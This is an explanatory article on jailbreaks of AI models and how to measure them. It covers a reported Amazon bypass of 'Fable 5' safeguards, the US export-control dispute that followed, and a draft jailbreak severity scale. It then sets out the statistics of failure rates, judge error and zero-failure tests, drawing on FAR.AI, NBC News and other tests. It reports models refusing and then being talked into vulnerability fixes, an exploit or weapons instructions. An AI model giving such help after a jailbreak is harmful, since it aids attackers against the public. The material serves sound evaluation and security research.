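Even if every screenshot were genuine, selected examples would not be enough to establish a jailbreak across four subjects. Pliny would also have to show how well the method worked on requests that Pliny had not picked for publication. SecurityWeek reported no independent examination of the screenshots, so the only detailed review came from the product's own developer. 0DIN, a firm that collects jailbreaks, later claimed that eleven techniques from its catalogue had worked on Fable 5 within hours of release, but this is also a vendor's own count.

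### What the Amazon researchers found

A second finding had much larger consequences. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, wrote a report on a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has not publicly given its own account of the work. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, the company did not confirm that it had tested the model, but it acknowledged that governments often consult it about security risks. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic, government officials and Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report.

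According to Moussouris's account, relayed by CyberScoop, the researchers gave three Claude models (Fable 5, Mythos and Opus) batches of open-source code known to be vulnerable. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers found a way round the refusal. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reported her description that the model then produced corrections to the code, and the researchers turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the corrections. A model has to find a flaw before it can correct it, so an attacker could use the same process to find flaws.

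On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

That addition matters because Anthropic treats exploits differently from code corrections. After access returned, it published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block. The list classes correcting simple or already identified flaws as harmless, but puts developing exploits in a high-risk group that Anthropic expects to block. By this standard, the model could properly provide the code corrections, but the classifiers may have failed by allowing the exploit. Anthropic nonetheless classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported so far as minor. It argued that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless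 requests as a margin of safety, and that the Amazon technique only entered this margin.

Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass, because defenders need models to do this work. But Fable 5 helped after first refusing, which was a failure by the system's own standard at the time. Whether the help was dangerous is a separate question, as it is for the bioweapons answers that NBC News obtained.

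### The export-control order

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its report. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said the report showed how researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

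The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials told Axios that they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

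The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

In the calls, Amodei reportedly argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a universal jailbreak that would open up the whole system. The Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays this account from Politico. The officials were not persuaded. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they felt they had "proof" that the findings were enough to raise national security concerns. Fortune (2026) reported their position that the bypass had unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

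Amodei's point about breadth does not address the officials' point about danger, because even a narrow jailbreak could do great harm if it revealed one unknown flaw in software that hospitals and banks use. Anthropic later accepted this in principle in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which lets assessors raise a grade because of a single severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

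The officials had to show that the bypass unlocked Mythos's dangerous abilities, not just that it existed. That required an output that other available tools could not have supplied. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If so, the government's case depended on whether the bypass gave access to that level of skill.

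Officials may also have had another reason for the order. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the government was concerned that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, but it was unclear which group it was, how it got access or how the White House knew. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations, and that it blocks its products inside China. Outsiders cannot weigh this concern without the evidence, and even if it were true, it would not show how broad the bypass was.

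The June order raises the question of whether one failure justifies withdrawing a product. The answer depends on the harm the failure could cause as well as on how broad it is.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated its claims that the safeguards "greatly reduce" the likelihood of misuse and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon finding could not refute either claim. Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model, which only a comparison with those models could refute.

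Anthropic also wrote in the statement that nobody had disclosed to it even a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. This claim was easier to refute, because one verified harmful result that the company had already received would be enough. Anthropic's defence therefore depended on the Amazon outputs being harmless, and it tested other models to try to show this.

### Other models and the same vulnerabilities

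Anthropic reported on 30 June that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also tried the one exploit demonstration on eight models, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce it.

Evaluating the officials' allegation required a baseline like this one, because the allegation was about abilities that only a Mythos-level model has. If Anthropic's tests are sound, any help that the outputs in the Amazon report gave an attacker was also available elsewhere.

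The findings do not show what else the technique could have obtained. The researchers used known vulnerabilities that weaker models could also find, so the test could not reveal whether the bypass gave access to Fable 5's stronger abilities. A better test would check whether Fable 5, when a tester uses the technique, finds flaws that Mythos 5 can find and other models cannot. Anthropic's list of what it blocks includes a jailbreak that lets Fable 5 reliably identify kinds of vulnerability that no other model can.

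Other security experts sided with Anthropic on the main point. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the order was a misreading of the research. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, which about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and a Kimi model could do similar reviews. Kahn's report does not mention any new tests behind the letter, so it is best read as informed opinion from people who use these tools.

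### The return of Fable 5

Over the weekend after the order, Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable*, talks on Monday 15 June ended without a change, and officials still believed that people could disable some of the model's guardrails. They were probably right, since Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, but officials and the company disagreed about how much this mattered.

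On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. The company reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few remaining answers might contain information too vague to help an attacker. Because this claim is about the rate for one technique, neither a single success with that technique nor a success with a different one would refute it.

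Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the weakness, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she seems to have been wrong about the specific technique. She seems to have been at least partly right that a fix would make the model worse, since Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

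These events have had little independent checking. Moussouris read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, but the published accounts do not describe her repeating the experiments. The results for other models and the 99 percent figure come from Anthropic itself. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they found both "extraordinarily strong", but its summary gives no figures. None of these accounts describes an outside test of the disputed point, whether the bypass could reach abilities that only Mythos-level models have.

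### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic drew the lesson that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- *Breadth* is how many distinct targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
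- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

In the fuller draft, assessors add the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Two of the criteria correspond to the degrees of breadth. The breadth score depends on how well a technique works across different requests, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability gets 0. Ease of weaponization depends partly on how well a technique works across repeated tries. One that works on the first or second attempt scores higher than one that needs many. A single transcript isn't enough to determine either score.

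If a jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, scoring stops and the finding gets level 0, however broad or easy the technique is. By Anthropic's account, every model tested could do the same as in the Amazon finding, so that finding would probably get level 0. The officials would presumably have scored capability gain higher, so the scale would not have ended the June dispute, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed about one measurable thing, capability gain.

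The draft also makes the score depend on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw at that time, before any other tool could, the model would have received a high score. The same output today scores 0 for capability gain because every scanner can detect the flaw. This seems right as a measure of danger, but it means that calling a jailbreak minor is a claim about the other tools available as well as about the model.

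The companies that would apply the scale have an interest in low scores, so it matters who does the scoring. A score of 0 should also require that someone has tried the technique on hard cases. Otherwise a powerful technique could get a 0 because the first person to find it tested it only on easy ones.

### The "jailbreak-proof" models of August 2025

A failure can also seem to refute a claim the developer did not make. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that people had broken the company's "jailbreak-proof" models on the first day. If OpenAI had promised that the models were jailbreak-proof, one verified jailbreak would have been enough to prove it wrong.

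The safety sections of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) make no such promise. OpenAI wrote that it trained the models to be robust to jailbreaks, which describes an aim rather than a result. When it added known jailbreaks to requests from its own safety tests, both models did about as well as an earlier model, o4-mini, and it concluded that they were "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". It also reported that they were worse than o4-mini at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

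A new jailbreak on launch day does not contradict any of this. Someone could refute the comparison with o4-mini by testing all three models on the same jailbreaks and finding that the new models failed much more often. A fair criticism of "relatively robust" is that the phrase is so vague it would be hard to refute.

OpenAI had also assumed that attackers could remove the refusals. It warned that determined people could retrain the models to bypass them, and that it could not add protections or withdraw access after releasing the models. So it trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and gave it extra training in biology and hacking. It reported that even this version did not reach "High", the level of dangerous ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. To refute that claim, a critic would have to show that the model can reach "High" after retraining.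 A jailbreak does not refute OpenAI's main safety argument, because it shows that the model will answer but not how much its answers could help.

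## What a failure rate measures

Whether a safeguard "blocks most attempts", or a jailbreak "works across a subject", depends on how often something happens. Testers answer such questions with a failure rate. This is a probability, and it has a definite value only once someone has fixed six things:

1. the model, in a stated version
2. its settings, such as the temperature, the system prompt and any filters
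3. the set of requests
4. the method, which may be to ask directly or to use a particular jailbreak
5. the number of tries at each request, and the rule for combining them
6. the judge

A failure rate is the probability that the judge counts a failure when the tester takes a request from the set and gives it to the model in the stated way. Changing any part of this definition other than the model can change the rate. Kaur makes the same point with a slightly different list of factors, and concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model.

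### FAR.AI's tests of Kimi and DeepSeek

A failure rate can change greatly with the test method. FAR.AI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 9 November 2026, covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model's failure rate was 0.3 percent for direct requests and up to 99.4 percent with one short jailbreak text, identical every time.

If each figure is a plain share of answers, a reader can work out the smallest sample that could produce it. One compliant answer in 285 is 0.351 percent, which rounds to 0.4, so a result of 0.3 percent needs at least 286 answers. By the same reasoning, 99.4 percent needs at least 154. These are large samples for quick tests.

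Six months earlier, FAR.AI had found much the same pattern in another Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through the developer's own API. The model blocked every direct request. Three jailbreaks then succeeded 100, 99.6 and 99.6 percent of the time, and none fell below 98 percent in any subject.

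The post does not state how many requests the testers used, how many times they tried each one, or who or what judged the answers. A rate of 99.6 percent requires at least 223 answers, so the sample was probably not tiny. The omission of the judge matters more, because "success" could mean that the model began to comply or that an expert found the answer dangerous. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability on biology, chemistry and coding tasks. This makes empty answers less likely, but it is a separate measurement from the success rate.

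A model's ability to carry out a harmful request can also change independently of its willingness. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed data about hacking from K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained with that data. Nobody outside the company had verified these results. If they are right, Moonshot made the model somewhat worse at hacking, and a compliance rate would not show this.

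### Ordinary users and attackers

The 0.3 percent figure is how often the model gives dangerous help to someone who asks in plain words and does not try again after a refusal. It is not the chance that an ordinary conversation goes wrong, because most people never make such a request. If one message in 10,000 asked for this kind of help, a 0.3 percent failure rate would mean about 30 harmful answers a day on a service that handles 100 million messages a day. FAR.AI measured the failure rate but not how common the requests are. Its requests were also about attacks, so neither the failure rate nor this estimate applies to the answers about suicide and self-harm that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in GPT-5.

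The 99.4 percent figure applies to an attacker who already has the jailbreak. An attacker will use the best method he can get, so the highest rate among known methods matters more to him than the average. The highest of several measured rates tends to be slightly too high, because luck helps decide which one is highest. If five set-ups all had a true rate of 95 percent and a tester tried 154 requests in each, the highest measured rate would be about 97 percent on average. At rates this close to 100 percent, the difference hardly matters to an attacker.

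A success rate doesn't measure the work of finding the method. Struppek and colleagues estimated that finding their three jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. The quickest had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked on the new model without changes.

FAR.AI's leaderboard expresses the same idea as a dollar cost. Its release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It warns that the costs apply to an attacker with its own tools and are only a rough measure of difficulty.

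The leaderboard also contains rates that are shares of attack methods, not of requests. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (6 percent) were universal jailbreaks, as were 385 of 500 attacks that experts had helped to design (77 percent). A headline that Grok "fails 77 percent of the time" would wrongly present the second figure as a share of requests.

### Counting several tries

Many tests try each request several times and count a failure if any try succeeds. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that all *K* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

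1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each try has a 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The table gives the result for other values.

| Chance per try | Any success in 15 tries | Any success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 4.4 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 percent | 14 percent | 63 percent |
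| 10 percent | 79 percent | over 99.9 percent |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published result that depended heavily on this rule. Huang and colleagues had compared their own jailbreaking method with an established one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, and reported success rates of 89 percent for theirs and 31 percent for the established one. For the established method, they judged one answer to each request. For their own, they generated 392 answers to each request and judged only the one that a program picked as most likely to be harmful. If a request had a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries would produce at least one about 98 percent of the time. Their method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers.

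The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of getting a harmful answer, which is rarely true. For example, 100 requests might get harmful answers on an average of 1 percent of tries. If each request has a 1 percent chance, about 63 of them will have gotten a harmful answer at least once after 100 tries each. If one request always gets a harmful answer and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 percent, but the count stays at one request however often the tester repeats them.

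FAR.AI's 0.3 percent failure rate for direct requests to Kimi could be spread evenly across requests or concentrated in a few. If every request has a 0.3 percent chance of being answered, a user who asks 100 times has about a one-in-four chance of getting an answer. If the model always answers a few requests that its safeguards cover badly and refuses the rest, repeating the refused ones won't work. A tester can distinguish these cases by repeating each request and reporting how often it is answered.

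Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The average success rate per try stayed at about 20 percent under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, which can produce a success over 49 tries.

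The right rule depends on whom the rate concerns. A single-try rate suits a person who asks once, while an any-of-*K* rate suits an attacker who can easily repeat a request and recognise a good answer. Leaving out *K* is a mistake because readers then can't tell which situation the rate describes.

A third figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was reported without the rule behind it. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of attacks that plant instructions in the material a model processes. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a success rate of 64.7 percent for these attacks on Kimi, but not the number of tries. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the tracker's scores as the share of cases in which a model was compromised "within 15 attacks". If each attack had the same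 independent chance of success, 64.7 percent would correspond to about 6.7 percent per attack. This assumption is crude, since the model probably fails at once in some cases and never in others, but a reader who took 64.7 percent for the chance that a single attack works could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

### Errors by the judge

A judge makes two kinds of error, and a separate rate describes each. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Real failures and harmless outputs both add to the count, so on average

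observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model fails on 2 percent of requests, and the judge flags 90 percent of failures (its TPR) and 5 percent of harmless outputs (its FPR). It then flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 percent of all outputs correctly and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 percent by mistake. The reported failure rate is 6.7 percent, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the recorded failures are harmless outputs. The judge is right about 95 percent of the time, but harmless outputs outnumber failures by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the failures do.

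With the same judge, the overestimate shrinks as the true failure rate rises, reaches zero at one third, and then becomes an underestimate. If the model fails 90 percent of the time, the judge will report about 81.5 percent, because missed failures now outnumber false alarms. Quick tests of well-protected models are therefore likely to overstate the failure rate, and tests of a strong jailbreak may understate it.

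A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2 percent, which is the correct rate. But when failures are rare, a small error in the FPR can change the result a lot. If the tester believes that the FPR is 4 percent when it is really 5, she will get an estimate of 3.1 percent, and if she believes that it is 6 percent, she will get 0.8. To use the formula at such low rates, she would have to know the FPR to a fraction of a percentage point, which would require people to label thousands of harmless outputs.

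Reading only the flagged outputs takes much less work. In a test of 250 requests, the judge in the example would flag about 17. If a competent person reads all 17 and removes the false positives, the only remaining errors are the failures the judge missed, and the observed rate falls from 6.7 percent to about 1.8 percent.

If a judge flags real failures at least as often as harmless outputs, the formula also implies that its FPR can't exceed the observed rate, apart from sampling error. The observed rate on direct requests in FAR.AI's Kimi test was 0.3 percent, so the judge must have flagged hardly any ordinary refusals by mistake. All of the 0.3 percent could still be mistakes, in which case the true rate for direct requests would be zero. Misread refusals can't explain the 99.4 percent, but a judge that is accurate on short refusals may be poor on long technical answers, and the 99.4 percent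 could be too high if the judge accepted vague or wrong answers as harmful help.

When Erez and colleagues had two judges score the same replies, the judges disagreed on 97 percent of them in one category of attack and on 1.3 percent in another. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can move a reported score by up to 33 percent in either direction. Because disagreement varies so much between kinds of attack, a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one kind. Judges can also make different errors on different models, which biases a ranking of those models.

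### Requests that resemble each other

Testers often build a large set of requests from a few *templates*, sentence patterns in which they swap a word or a name. Ten templates with 25 variants each make 250 requests. But a model that refuses one variant of a template will probably refuse most of the others, so these 250 answers carry less information than answers to 250 unrelated requests.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation, here written *r*. It is 0 if two answers from the same template are no more alike than two from different templates, and 1 if all the answers from a template are the same. With *n* requests in groups of *m*, the number of unrelated requests that would carry the same information is

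*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 250 requests come in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 74 unrelated requests would. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and 250 / 3.4 is about 74.

Even a correlation of 0.1 allows large differences between templates. If the average failure rate is 30 percent, the rates for individual templates would typically lie 14 or 15 points above or below it. A tester who happened to write two more weak templates would get a noticeably different average. If she treats the 250 answers as independent, she will report a margin of error of about 6 points, when it should be about 10.

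More variants of the same template soon add little information. With ten templates and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template, 1,000 variants of each, or 10,000 requests in all, carry the information of only about 99 unrelated requests. Adding further variants cannot raise that figure above 100. Forty templates with five variants each, only 200 requests, would carry the information of about 143.

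The same reasoning applies to repeated tries. Sending 30 requests ten times each gives 300 answers, but answers to the same request are usually much more alike than answers to different requests built from the same template. Repetition gives a better estimate of the failure rate on those 30 requests but adds little to what the tester knows about other requests.

This also applies to methods. FAR.AI used one text for all its jailbroken requests to Kimi. The 99.4 percent result is strong evidence about that text, but weaker evidence about how well the model resists jailbreaks in general, because the text is only one jailbreak and was not chosen at random.

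### The interval around one count

The standard way to express the uncertainty in a single count is the *Clopper-Pearson* interval, named after the statisticians who published it in 1934. It contains every true rate under which the observed count would not be too surprising. For 9 failures in 30 requests, the lower end is the rate at which a tester would see 9 or more failures only 2.5 percent of the time. This is about 15 percent. The upper end is the rate at which she would see 9 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, which is about 49 percent. Together the two ends leave out 5 percent, which makes this a 95 percent interval. (When the count is zero, the lower end is simply zero.)

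People call the interval *exact* because it uses the actual probability of each count instead of an approximation. If a tester repeated her test many times and computed the interval each time, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate, whatever that rate was. The share is usually higher than 95 percent, so the interval is a little wider than it has to be. For the invented reporter's 9 failures in 30, a common approximation gave a slightly narrower interval of 17 to 48 percent.

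The interval is most useful for extreme results, which sound more precise than they are. Cisco's 50 successes in 50 requests to R1 give an interval from about 93 to 100 percent. If FAR.AI's 0.3 percent for direct requests to Kimi was one compliant answer in 286, the smallest sample that fits, the true rate could be from about 0.009 to 1.9 percent. If it was 3 in 1,000, the range would be about 0.06 to 0.9 percent. For the jailbroken requests, 153 successes in 154 would put the true rate above 96 percent. Even with the smallest possible sample, the jailbreak's effect is beyond doubt, but the rate for direct requests is uncertain by a large factor.

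All of this assumes that the answers are independent and the judge is right. In the earlier test of 250 requests, the true rate was 2 percent and the judge flagged 17 outputs. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 17 in 250 is about 4 to 11 percent, which excludes the true rate. If the requests came from ten templates, they count as about 74 unrelated requests with 5 failures, and the interval widens to about 2.2 to 15 percent, which still just misses the true rate. A wider interval can't correct for a biased judge, because it only accounts for chance in which requests were drawn, and the judge would make the same kind of mistakes on any draw.

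### The share in the test and the share in the world

Even with a large sample and a perfect judge, a test can give a misleading failure rate if its mix of requests differs from real use. Suppose 90 percent of the harmful requests people send to a chatbot are crude, and the chatbot fails on 1 percent of them. The other 10 percent are cleverly worded, and it fails on 60 percent of those. Its failure rate in real use is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60, or 6.9 percent. A tester who doesn't know these shares writes 500 requests of each kind and finds a failure rate of about 30.5 percent. Her 95 percent interval runs from roughly 28 to 33 percent, far above the real rate.

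If she writes 10,000 requests in the same proportions, the interval will shrink to about one point either way, still around 30.5. The interval describes what would happen if she drew more requests from her own idea of what a harmful request looks like, so it contains no information about what other people type.

Two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro show that the choice of requests can affect the result. In FAR.AI's test, the model blocked every direct request. Ubicloud, a cloud company, tested the same model with harmful requests from two public collections, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, and gave it a refusal score of 84.42 out of 100. FAR.AI's requests were about mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, which developers probably train models hardest to refuse, while the public collections cover a wider range of harms. The two tests also used different judges, so it is unclear how much of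 the gap comes from the requests. The gap alone doesn't show that either result is wrong.

Sometimes the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests behind the Llama 2 figures of 31 and 83 percent, and found that many did not break the companies' rules under any reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80 percent for jailbreaks in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's rules. That conclusion would have been wrong even if the study had correctly judged whether the models answered.

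Testers can always report the failure rate in their own test. That figure needs no confidence interval and remains true however strange the requests were. FAR.AI's Kimi post presents its 0.3 percent this way, as a result "in our tests".

To estimate how often a model fails in real use, an evaluator must define the requests the rate covers, such as all the harmful requests that a service's users send in a month, and then sample from those requests or from a set that resembles them. Kaur lists three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from a test. The sample must be large enough, the test's requests must represent those in use, and a good result must reflect general safety and not just the particular requests tested. A confidence interval addresses only the first condition.

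Outsiders can rarely meet the second condition, because they can't see what a chatbot's users type. The developer can see it, within the limits of its privacy rules. It could draw a random sample of real conversations, have people read the ones a judge flags and some it doesn't, and estimate the real-world failure rate directly. An outside tester can help by reporting a separate rate for each sort of request. In the example, anyone who later learned that only 10 percent of real requests were cleverly worded could combine her rates of 1 and 60 percent to get 6.9 percent.

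Attackers choose their requests and methods by what works, and they change them when a developer blocks one, so last month's share of successful attacks may be a poor guide to next month's. A representative sample is therefore the wrong thing to collect. A tester does better to pick a specific task, such as getting help with any request in a stated subject, and measure how often the best method she can find succeeds and how much work it took to find. Struppek and colleagues' figures of 15 minutes and 100 percent are measurements of this kind. They apply to DeepSeek's own API in May 2026, and a company that hosts the model behind its own filters could get a different rate.

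## What follows when a test finds no failure

In some quick tests, the model refuses every request, including any sent with a jailbreak. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra told a 1969 NATO conference in Rome that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. This holds for existence claims about chatbots. One verified failure proves that a model can fail, but no number of refusals proves that it cannot, because the next request might work.

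A test that finds no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the limit is easy to calculate. Twenty refusals in twenty attempts can't prove that a model never fails, but they make it very unlikely that it fails half the time.

### The rule of three

The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the failure rate. This chance falls as *p* rises. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which it has dropped to 5 percent:

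(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a test finds no failure in *n* tries, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out the rule in a 1983 medical paper. After 300 tries without a failure, the limit is about 1 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, at least 95 percent of such tests would find a failure.

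*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for samples of more than 30. According to the paper, surgeons were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of endoscopic operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations has good evidence that the death rate is below 1 percent. But if the rate were half a percent, she would have had about a 22 percent chance of seeing no deaths.

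For small samples, the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), is better than the rule of three. For 20 tries with no failures, it gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent, whereas the rule of three gives 15 percent. Both are one-sided 95 percent limits, since the lower limit is zero anyway. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent at the upper end, which would raise the limit for 20 tries to 16.8 percent.

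The limit is the highest failure rate consistent with the test result, and treating it as an estimate can lead to errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a tester sends 20 requests in each of ten subjects and gets 200 refusals. The limit for each subject is 13.9 percent, so someone who adds up the ten limits will expect about 1.4 failures from one more request in each subject. But the 200 refusals together limit the average rate to 1.5 percent, so the expected number of failures in those ten requests is at most about 0.15.

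### Twenty refusals from GPT-5

NBC News published its test of OpenAI's models in October 2025. Its reporters combined a single jailbreak, a short text that any user could type, with questions the models would normally refuse, such as how to make a dangerous poison or defraud a bank. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI ChatGPT Models Reportedly Jailbroken to Provide Chemical, Biological, and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes the jailbreak as publicly documented. NBC News wrote only that thousands of jailbreaks are public, and it withheld the wording of the one it used because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several models.

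| Model | Tests in which the jailbreak worked | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together | 243 of 250 (97.2 percent) | 94 to 99 percent |
| o4-mini | 93 percent, number of tests not given | Cannot be calculated |
| GPT-5-mini | 49 percent, number of tests not given | Cannot be calculated |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | 0 to 13.9 percent |

The 20 refusals are consistent with a jailbreak that never works on GPT-5, but also with one that works 5 percent of the time, which would still fail 20 times in a row in about 36 percent of tests. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who can repeat the request.

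But GPT-5 almost certainly fails less often than GPT-5-mini. If it failed 49 percent of the time, the chance of 20 refusals in a row would be 0.51^20, or about one in 700,000. That calculation treats 49 percent as exact, although NBC did not report how many tests it was based on. The smallest number of tests that could give 49 percent is 35, with 17 failures. Even with so few tests, if the two models were equally vulnerable, the chance that all 17 failures would fall on GPT-5-mini would be only about one in 15,000.

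Both calculations assume that the 20 tests were independent. If the reporters asked variants of a few questions, the 20 answers might be only as informative as five unrelated ones. The limit on GPT-5's failure rate would then rise to about 45 percent, and a model that failed 49 percent of the time would have a 3 percent chance of passing. The comparison with GPT-5-mini would still be fairly well supported, but the test would provide very little evidence of how safe GPT-5 is.

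The jailbreak's success on four other OpenAI models also makes GPT-5's refusals stronger evidence. If every model had refused, readers might have suspected that the jailbreak was faulty or that the reporters had entered it wrongly. NBC also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok, with a series of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and all of them declined. NBC gave no counts for these models. If each had received only three questions, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 63 percent.

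The null result covers only one method. According to OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), the security firm NeuralTrust had in August used a different method, which takes several messages, to get GPT-5 to give instructions for a petrol bomb. The requests differed too, since a petrol bomb is far less dangerous than the weapons NBC asked about. The two results don't conflict, because NBC's 20 refusals don't show that GPT-5 resists jailbreaks in general. NBC wrote only that the model did not appear to be susceptible to the method it had found.

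The result also doesn't cover ChatGPT as a whole, because ChatGPT switches users to GPT-5-mini once they reach a message limit. The limit for paying Plus users was 160 messages in three hours. If this jailbreak never worked on GPT-5 and half of a user's attempts went to GPT-5-mini, about a quarter of all the attempts would succeed.

NBC sent its findings to OpenAI, which had invited reports of vulnerabilities in August. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates the company's usage policies, that OpenAI constantly refines its models to address such risks, and that it regularly holds events such as vulnerability challenges. In the reply as NBC reported it, the spokesperson did not dispute any of the counts. According to the AI Incident Database's summary, OpenAI committed to further safeguards in response to the findings, but NBC's article includes no specific commitment.

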